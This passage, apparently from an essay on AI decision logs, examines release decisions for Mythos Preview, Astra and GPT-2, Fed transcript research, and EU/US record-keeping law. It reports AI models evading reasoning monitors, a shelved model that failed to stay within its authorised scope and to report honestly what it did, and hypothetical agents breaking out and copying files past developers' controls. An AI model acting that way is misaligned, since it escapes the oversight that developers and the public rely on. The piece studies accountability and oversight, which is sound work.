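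Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was one of several employees who argued in 2020, in memos and on Slack, over whether a companion app called Replika should be allowed to use OpenAI's technology. Some thought it too risky, while others thought that adults should decide for themselves. Anyone who could read those memos could check whether her claim reflects hindsight bias.

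### Mythos Preview and the system card

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview shows how much reasoning a company can publish before it knows the outcome. Early in training, staff saw signs that the model would be very capable. They were worried enough that, for the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and employees got an early version on 24 February 2026.

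Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. This ability would help defenders repair their software, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic therefore gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. The card explains that, under the policy, experts write up their findings, colleagues give feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment. It doesn't identify who made the separate decision to restrict the model, or include any of the colleagues' feedback.

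The card is much better at recording Anthropic's doubts. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, but held that conclusion with "less confidence than for any prior model". The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI speeding up its research. The company found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. Because the model had reached the top of the scale on many tests, staff also had to rely more on trends and colleagues' impressions. If one of these conclusions proves wrong, later readers can see how confident Anthropic was in April 2026.

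Anthropic corrected the card the next day and listed the changes. One change removed a quotation that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model. The original text is gone from the corrected card, whereas a line struck out in an emergency commander's log stays readable, but readers can still see from the list what kind of error it was.

The card gives less detail about what would change the decision. Anthropic planned to use its findings when releasing future models, but it set no conditions for opening Mythos Preview to everyone and no date for reconsidering. In a separate report on the model's alignment risks, Anthropic said it planned to ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. Reviewers can object if the company removes an important passage, but they can't recover reasons that the company never recorded.

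Developers are also least likely to publish system cards for some of the decisions that would be most instructive. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". It didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the update to be subtle, and it later admitted that the release notes had said too little. A shelved model never launches, so it may never get a system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was its first for a model it had not made generally available.

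### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI disclosed more dates for Astra than for the other three decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The company was pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

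On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some training. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, said the pause had lasted two weeks and reported that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI released the model on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

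The words "cannot rule out" in OpenAI's August statement are useful because they show that the company delayed Astra because of a possibility, more than three weeks before it had enough evidence to confirm the rating. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the statement would have protected the people who ordered the delay from looking foolish.

The reason for the training pause is less clear. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused to make its training systems more secure after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. But in August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Axios may have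 read too much into the remark, or further training may have improved the model. A log entry written on the day of the pause would record why OpenAI paused.

The restart raises a similar problem. OpenAI resumed the large run after putting "new safety and security requirements" in place. It describes the general areas it worked on, such as network controls and monitoring, but doesn't say what level each had to reach or who confirmed that it had. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI resumed the run because it had passed a test staff set beforehand or because two more weeks had gone by and people felt reassured.

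OpenAI published test results for the release itself. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the July hacking test and planted forbidden targets. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These results support the claim that Astra was safer than Sol, but Astra was also better at hacking. OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, including software that can stop a task, but it doesn't explain why 91.5% was high enough or what figure would have delayed the release again.

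One of those safeguards is monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in the system card published with Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. It said it released Astra anyway because the evasion appeared largely when researchers had instructed the model to evade, it seemed mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning, and Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security restrictions. OpenAI added that it took the trend seriously and was still investigating.

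That passage is close to a good log entry because it includes a finding that counted against the release and the reasons for overriding it. However, it does not say what later finding would change the decision. If the company had written, for example, that it would withdraw the model if evasion occurred without any instruction to evade, outsiders would know what to watch for.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

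On 28 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. Other developers can learn more from this than from a statement that the model failed its safety tests, because it suggests that training the model to be persistent may have made it worse at stopping when it should. However, OpenAI had not established the cause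 and planned to investigate.

Jain didn't give enough detail for outsiders to check the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Wall Street Journal did not identify the two safety evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, so how much worse it did also matters. Jain said that the bar was particularly high for models released to users, which implies a lower bar for use inside the company, so a shelved model may still be in use there.

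Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (The Geek, *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the model is rated Critical for hacking. It is also OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

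Further training may have fixed the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, or the company may have accepted more risk for a better product. To find out, a reader would have to know which two evaluations were involved and compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies also reverse the rules that govern their releases. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

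To predict what Anthropic will do, outsiders must still judge whether its safeguards are adequate, as they did under the old pledge, but now they must also judge how far ahead of its competitors it is. That depends on models the competitors haven't released. This mattered in August, when OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to do the same.

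In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic explains that with the move to version 3.0 it no longer assigns each model an "AI Safety Level" and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It calls the resulting changes in how it discusses evaluations "relatively subtle". Anthropic doesn't mention the pledge there. The omission may be innocent, because the passage is meant to help people read test results, but a reader who relied on it would not learn that Anthropic had dropped the pledge.

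Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February, the day employees got the early version of Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, but if the people revising the policy had already seen how capable the model was, any explanation of the change should take that into account. The restriction in April makes the change harder to interpret, because Anthropic was then more cautious than its new policy required. Neither the critics who cite the dropped pledge nor the supporters who cite the restriction know how the company's leaders weighed the two.

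### GPT-2, a decision with a review date

OpenAI came closer to a public decision log in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a much smaller version. The company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It acknowledged that other researchers could build something similar, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

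OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, and published a dated explanation each time. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers can see what the company believed at each stage, but not which employees disagreed. Delaying release was easier then, because ChatGPT was still three years away and few customers were asking for the model.

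In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares the two restrictions. He observes that the fear of GPT-2 sounds funny now, since the model was harmless, but was highly reasonable at the time. OpenAI did not know what it had built, whereas Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview break into real software. Readers can judge OpenAI fairly because the 2019 posts recorded its uncertainty before anyone knew the outcome.

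It is unclear whether OpenAI needed to delay the release of the full GPT-2 model. The lack of misuse by November could mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous, or that the gradual release gave people time to prepare. OpenAI could have made its experiment more informative by writing down in February how much misuse of the small version would lead it to hold back the next one.

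## Does keeping a record change what people say and decide?

People who know that others will read their reasons may prepare better, but they may also keep quiet about doubts that could embarrass them. Both seem to have happened at the US Federal Reserve after 1993, when the officials who set interest rates learned that the public would one day read what they said in their meetings. There is much less evidence that their decisions changed.

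### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates at eight regular meetings a year. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. They had also kept typed transcripts, but members believed that nothing survived once the staff reused the tapes. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones, each with a five-year delay.

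Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that if members had to worry about half-formed ideas being published, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing the four years before the discovery with the four years after. In the debate on interest rates, the average member used 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers. They seem to have talked with each other less and read out prepared remarks more.

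Other things changed in those years, including the economy. The Fed also began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with each other. An official with decades at the Fed already has a reputation, while a newcomer still has to earn one, so newcomers should have reacted more strongly to the prospect of outside readers. For each measure of what a member said at a meeting, the researchers fitted this equation:

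*measure = member's usual level + general level at that meeting + η × experience + φ × experience × after + random variation*

"Experience" is the member's years of work in the Federal Reserve system, and "after" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The general level at each meeting accounts for anything that affected all members alike, such as a recession. The coefficient φ is the change in the effect of each year of experience once members knew about the transcripts. It was −0.21 for the count of numbers a member cited when discussing the economy. This means a newcomer's count rose by about four more per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, a difference of roughly half the earlier average.

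The table gives this 20-year comparison for eight measures, as a percentage of each measure's average before the change. In the first main part of each meeting, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, the chair proposed an interest rate and the others had to react. The last column is a check. For it, Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had come in October 1990 and used only meetings from before the real change, so those figures should be close to zero.

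| What newcomers did, compared with veterans | After the real change in 1993 | After the pretended change in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: numbers cited | +48% | +48% |
| Economy: time spent on data | +24% | −18% |
| Economy: similarity to colleagues' topics | −7% | +3% |
| Interest rates: numbers cited | +78% | −27% |
| Interest rates: statements made | −34% | −19% |
| Interest rates: questions asked | −52% | −24% |
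| Interest rates: similarity to colleagues' topics | +6% | −1% |
| Interest rates: predicted chance of agreeing with the chair | +3.5% | −0.1% |

All the figures for 1993 are statistically significant, and none of the figures for 1990 are. The first row is unconvincing, though, because the pretended change produced as large an effect as the real one. Hansen and colleagues attribute the 1990 figure to noise, but then the 1993 figure could be partly noise too. The evidence for better preparation is stronger in the other rows on data and numbers, where the 1990 effects are in the opposite direction to the 1993 effects.

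Hansen and colleagues call the extra preparation "discipline". Newcomers arrived with more data and raised topics that their colleagues had not. The researchers call the second effect "conformity". When the discussion turned to interest rates, newcomers spoke up less often and kept closer to the topics everyone else was discussing.

### Did members dissent less?

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee rarely voted against the chair, even when they disagreed with him. Meade (2005) used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to identify who objected to Greenspan's proposals during the discussion. She found that members disagreed about 30% of the time when they discussed short-term interest rates, but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of votes in their private conferences but only 9% of official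 decisions. A log that recorded only the final vote would miss most of this disagreement.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the same data and concluded that the prospect of publication had made members more reluctant to object. In an earlier version (2004), they reported this effect for opinions on both the current interest rate and which way the committee should lean in future.

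The comparison of newcomers with veterans supports this conclusion less firmly. Hansen and colleagues used Meade's data to learn which topics dissenters tend to talk about, then estimated from each member's topics how likely that member was to agree with the chair. This probability rose by 3.5%, or about three percentage points, for newcomers relative to veterans. Because members agreed most of the time anyway, that may be a fifth of the dissent the method had predicted before 1993. But when they used the dissents Meade had recorded instead of these estimates, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

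Hansen and colleagues also tried to work out which effect mattered more. They measured whether the topics a member raised at one meeting came up in other members' remarks at the next. Newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 1% to 6% relative to that of veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. They conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

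That conclusion may not hold for a committee that reviews dangerous technology. A newcomer can bring useful data that everybody then discusses, and still not say that the plan is a mistake. In a decision about releasing an AI model, the harm from one suppressed objection could outweigh the benefit of a great deal of extra preparation.

None of this shows that the committee chose different interest rates. Meade reports that Greenspan's proposals nearly always passed unchanged in the formal vote. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that US monetary policy improved.

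### Talking before the meeting

Committee members who want to argue without a record can do so before the meeting. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) explains why they might want to, using a model in which three experts must decide whether to change an interest rate. Each expert is either competent or not, and nobody, including the expert, knows which. Competent experts always judge the economy correctly, so they agree with each other, while the others guess. Disagreement therefore shows that at least one of them is incompetent, so all three want to hide it from the public.

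If the public can read a transcript, the experts have a reason to settle their differences over lunch before the meeting and show only agreement in the meeting itself. The transcript doesn't change the decision if all three experts come to lunch, but if one is left out, the other two may decide without that person's information. The decision is then typically worse than if the committee had met in private without a transcript.

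Secrecy can also distort decisions in the model. Suppose that half of all experts are competent, and that the committee should change the rate only if all three members favour it. An outsider who sees a change can infer that all three agreed. Under the paper's formula, the outsider should then put the chance that any one member is competent at 64%, compared with 46% if the rate stays the same. Experts who care enough about their reputations will sometimes change the rate when only two of them favour it, because a change makes them look more competent.

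Swank and colleagues consider the FOMC's record after 1993 broadly consistent with their model. Private conversations certainly took place. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But these visits probably don't explain the newcomers' behaviour, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out the governors and looked only at the regional presidents.

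An AI developer's staff could move a discussion off the record even more easily. In the invented case of 3 March, the responder and the research lead talked by phone before the responder wrote the entry. The entry records that the research lead agreed, but if she argued for stopping the run and then gave in, readers won't know.

People can also respond to outside readers by writing less. The Standard's *Fed minutes due as analysts debate whether Warsh will curtail them* reported in July 2026 that some analysts expected shorter minutes under the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh. Investors search the minutes for hints about future interest rates, and Warsh prefers not to give any.

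### What people who work with algorithms report

The FOMC is a small and unusual group. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of workplaces. It draws on responses from 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work, in areas such as hiring, purchasing and logistics. The paper uses "accountability capture" to mean that an organisation has to rearrange its work to make it recordable, and that this rearrangement has effects of its own. The idea is adapted from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that companies reorganise activities so that computers can track them.

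Office attendance is one example of a record changing what people do. A company that wants staff in the office may record when they tap their cards at the door. Some employees respond by tapping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon reacted by counting only visits of at least two hours.

In the survey, 58 people said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour. Some had become more careful, and one respondent wrote that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

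One respondent in Chappidi and colleagues' study described coworkers who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The study did not count how many organisations keep records mainly for appearance. A log that locks each entry would make such alterations harder, but people could still write misleading entries.

The answers may depend largely on how organisations use the records. Forty-seven respondents said their employers used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described colleagues as depressed or less active because of an "Orwellian feeling". An on-call responder who expects to see an entry again at the annual review has a reason to write 90/10 when their actual view is 60/40.

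These figures are rough because the respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they were describing other people's behaviour from memory. Many of the records were automatic logs of what a system did, which require less honesty from employees than a log of their own reasoning.

### Judging the reasons or the result

Psychologists distinguish between holding people accountable for their decision process and holding them accountable for the outcome. Experiments have often favoured process accountability, although Patil, Vieider and Tetlock argue in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that this research has blind spots. Accountability can also amplify some biases while reducing others, according to a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, cited in Hall (2015).

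The difficulty of the task seems to matter. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three experiments in which people made judgements from several clues. When the task was simple and each clue counted separately, people who were accountable for their process did better than those accountable for outcomes. They did not have this advantage on complex tasks, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others.

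AI developers face both kinds of task. A request containing a password is a bad sign whatever else is going on. The scanning that OpenAI's responders investigated on 27 June was harder to interpret because it happened during a hacking test. If the experimental results apply here, having to explain their reasoning would have helped the responders less in judging the scanning than in judging the password request.

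The expected audience can also affect what people emphasise. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with real account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A responder who expects the research lead to read the log may likewise dwell on the nine hours of lost training, while one who expects a safety committee may dwell on the risk of a second way out.

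A decision log is meant to create process accountability, but whether it does depends on which entries people read. If managers open the log only after an incident, staff are still accountable for outcomes, and they will learn to write entries that would look good after a disaster. They might list every conceivable risk, or stop every run. In the earlier example, 498 of the 500 alerts led to nothing. If reviewers also regularly read some of the entries for those alerts, and criticise poor reasoning even when things turned out well, staff have more reason to believe that they are judged on their reasoning.

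### Who should write during an emergency?

Writing a log also takes time away from responding to the emergency. The invented entry of 3 March is about 170 words long, which takes more than four minutes to type at 40 words a minute. That delay may not matter if the responder has already blocked the address, but it could matter a great deal if the agent is copying passwords.

The hospital studies described earlier suggest that people can keep a good record of an emergency if their hands are free. That may be true of a resuscitation leader, but not of a busy anaesthetist. However, these studies compared recording methods and did not test a dedicated note-taker against responders who log their own work.

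A note-taker would probably record times and actions better, but somebody has to be awake and available, and the record may miss whatever happened before they arrived. A note-taker also can't record a reason that nobody says aloud. The responder would have to tell the note-taker "I'm about 60/40", and people may be less willing to admit uncertainty to a colleague than on a form, especially if the colleague is junior to them or works for another team.

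A lone responder at two in the morning may realistically write one line at the time ("blocked the address, letting it run, not sure") and add a fuller entry twenty minutes later, marked as late. The fuller entry would rely partly on memory, but the responder would probably still not know how the incident would end.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Before the 1993 discovery, FOMC members already knew that staff were taping them and that the chair could hear every word. They then learned that in five years strangers would read everything they had said. The studies therefore measure the effect of future publication, and a log that stays inside a company might have a weaker effect. It could also have a stronger one, because an internal log shows managers things they do not see now, such as an on-call engineer's doubts about a test that a senior colleague wants to continue.

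Like the FOMC, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a group of experts who deal with high-stakes questions and have time to prepare. If such a group knew that outsiders would eventually read its discussions, the Fed's experience suggests that members would bring more data and that newer members would object less. OpenAI's on-call staff are less like the FOMC because they don't have weeks to gather information, so they could lose some candour without gaining much preparation.

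AI developers' employees also have less job security than the FOMC's members. Fed governors serve full terms of 14 years, and regional presidents serve terms of five. Even so, Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, remarked that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. An engineer who could be fired next month has more reason to be careful, and anyone who might later apply to a rival has to consider what that rival will read. Fear of lawsuits, which hardly arises for a rate-setting committee, would also make employees more careful.

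Unlike the Fed, AI developers also have competitors that could use their records. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, several respondents worried about leaks of their records, and one wrote that leaked data "could help our competitors". Staff with this worry might leave out the technical details that make an entry useful, even if they were willing to record their doubts honestly.

Five years is also a much longer time in AI than in monetary policy. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that a former official named Hetzel wants even the Fed to publish its transcripts sooner. An AI developer that published its discussions after five years would now be releasing those from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Few of the technical secrets in them would still be worth stealing, but many of the people involved would have moved to other companies,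 where their old mistakes could still embarrass them.

Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England's practice as a way to keep the preparation while losing less of the candour. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their views on the second. The Bank publishes transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. An AI developer could let its safety group argue without a transcript, then have each member write down their own conclusion and reasons. This would record any remaining disagreement, but a member who initially opposed a release and changed their mind during the discussion would appear only as a supporter, unless members also recorded what they had thought beforehand.

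## Which records does the law require, and when can they be used against the developer?

A regulator or an injured person's lawyer may one day read a safety group's written reasons for approving a model. EU and US rules for AI developers mostly require system logs, test results and incident notices, and only a few require records of people's decisions. But courts can order a company to hand over almost any relevant record its staff have kept, even if no rule required it. A developer that keeps a candid log therefore takes a legal risk it could avoid by not keeping one, though it might then have to explain why it has no records.

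### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest record-keeping rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act's *Recital 71* explains that authorities need these records, together with technical documentation, to check that a system complies with the law and to monitor how it performs once on the market.

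*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads Article 12 as giving the logs three purposes: to help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, to help the provider monitor it after sale, and to help the customer monitor it in use. The Act lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That list includes the identity of the people who checked a match, but not their reasons for accepting it. The paper also notes that the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems never use the words "agent" or "reasoning".

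Providers and their customers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is a short time for an investigation. The New York Times published its account of the GPT-4o launch seven months later. By then, a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted all its logs from the launch.

A complete log of a system may still show little about the people overseeing it. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system, intervene and override it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can formally meet the recording duty without providing evidence that such oversight was possible. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June falls outside these rules, but a system log of it would likewise not show whether the responders believed they could stop the test.

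The technical documentation comes closer to recording people's decisions. Its contents, listed in the Act's Annex IV, include the main design choices, the reasons for them, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the legal requirements. A recital quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) adds that providers choosing how to manage risks should "document and explain the choices made". Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (*Article 18*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

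These are product design choices, though, which a company makes over months. They would not normally include a decision at two in the morning to let a test continue. Providers must also keep the documentation up to date, so a new explanation may replace an old one, whereas a log would keep both.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

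The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence in the system, but the article has no similar rule for the messages and notes of the people who ran it.

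After a company reports a serious incident, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. These may include a product recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Staff who expect such measures will be careful about what they put in the first report.

### Key decisions in the Code of Practice

The most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The Commission's power to demand information and enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

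The code's safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does cover human decisions. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in how they assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They must also be able to justify their choice of any practice they use to comply with the chapter.

Two details weaken this. First, signatories don't have to keep the information in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request", so a company could assemble its account of a decision after an incident, when hindsight can distort it. Second, the chapter seems to set no retention period for records of key decisions. It requires developers to keep technical documents for ten years, but that sentence comes before the one on key decisions and seems not to cover them.

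The chapter's rules on model reports are stronger. Before releasing a model, a signatory must explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. This is close to a log entry that includes a condition for reversing the decision. The public explanations for GPT-4o, Mythos Preview and Astra mostly lacked such a condition. However, the signatory only has to publish a summary, and it doesn't have to report who disagreed.

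OpenAI has signed the code, so the July incident shows how the code's incident rules would apply. A signatory has five days to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. It is debatable whether the rules cover a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and a version of it also took part.

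The initial report must include the chain of events, the harm and what the company has done in response. The company must then send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. That analysis covers the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including failed safeguards. The advice of 27 June could belong in the chain of events. But a company could fill that section with its agents' actions, as OpenAI did in its table of key events, and leave out what its staff decided.

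The final report must also include any patterns from the company's monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. To do this well, a developer would need to keep records of alerts that didn't lead to an incident, because it can't know in advance which ones will prove relevant.

| EU rule | What it covers | Does it cover people's decisions? | How long to keep the record |
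|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Only the identity of people who check biometric matches | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality documents for high-risk systems | Design choices and trade-offs | 10 years |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Notices and investigations of serious incidents | Not specifically | The article gives no period |
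| Code of Practice, incident reports | Serious incidents involving the largest general-purpose models | The company's response, without its reasons | At least 5 years |
| Code of Practice, key decisions | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Yes, but the company may compile the record later | The chapter gives no separate period |

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company doesn't have to record how it applied this procedure to a particular model or any objections to the decision.

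Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The notice must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a model. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July break-in injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

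SB 53 has one direct rule on keeping records. If a company removes text from a document before publishing it, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep that text for five years. This preserves the reasons for a decision only if someone wrote them in the document.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a company's models. A decision log would be the obvious evidence in such a case. If a company announced that its safeguards were adequate when its safety group had written that they were not, the log would show the contradiction. It would also be the company's best defence if the group had been confident in the safeguards.

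New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to document their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep that documentation for five years after they stopped deploying the model. Even that rule concerned tests, and an outsider who repeated one would learn what a model could do but not why executives had considered the result acceptable.

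### How a log reaches the other side in a lawsuit

A company may have to hand over a record that no law required it to keep. Suppose that in the hypothetical case of 3 March, the agent used a second way out at 02:50 and copied files from a hospital's supplier, and the supplier then sued the developer in a US federal court.

1. **Preservation.** The developer must keep relevant records from the moment it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before one begins. It has to suspend any automatic deletion of messages. In this example, the duty would probably begin within hours of the break-in.

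2. **Requests.** During discovery, the supplier asks for every document about the decision to let the run continue. The developer normally has 30 days to respond. It can object that a request is irrelevant or out of proportion to the case, but the 02:00 entry is plainly relevant. Trade secrets are not exempt, although a judge can restrict who sees them.

3. **Privilege.** The developer may withhold documents covered by legal privilege, but it has to identify them and give the reason. If the supplier objects, a judge decides, sometimes after reading the documents in private.

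4. **Trial.** US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement from outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. But the supplier can use an employee's statement about their own work against the company that employed them. If the company wants to rely on the same entry, it usually needs an exception, such as the one for business records made at or near the time as a regular practice.

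The last rule gives developers a reason to keep logs consistently. If staff write entries only when they feel nervous, the other side can probably still use them, but the company may struggle to show that they were a regular business record. Either side may also have to prove that nobody has altered an entry. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) makes the same point about technical evidence from AI systems, which needs a documented history of who held it to survive a challenge in court.

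Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects documents that the company or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. However, a court can order disclosure of the factual parts of those documents if the other side has a substantial need for them and no reasonable substitute.

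The 02:00 entry fits neither description. The responder wrote it to help whoever took over, and would have written it even without any legal concerns. Copying a lawyer into the entry would not change its purpose. If the responder had written to the company's lawyer at 02:10 to ask whether the company had a legal duty to warn anyone, that message would probably be privileged, but the facts in it would not be. The supplier's lawyers could still question the responder under oath about what they had seen and believed that night, though by then the responder might be relying more on hindsight than on memory.

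### Lawyers and written findings

Companies have tried to protect their incident investigations by having lawyers commission them. Capital One, an American bank, discovered in July 2019 that a hacker had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, for help with such incidents. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement for the same kind of work, but with Mandiant reporting to the lawyers.

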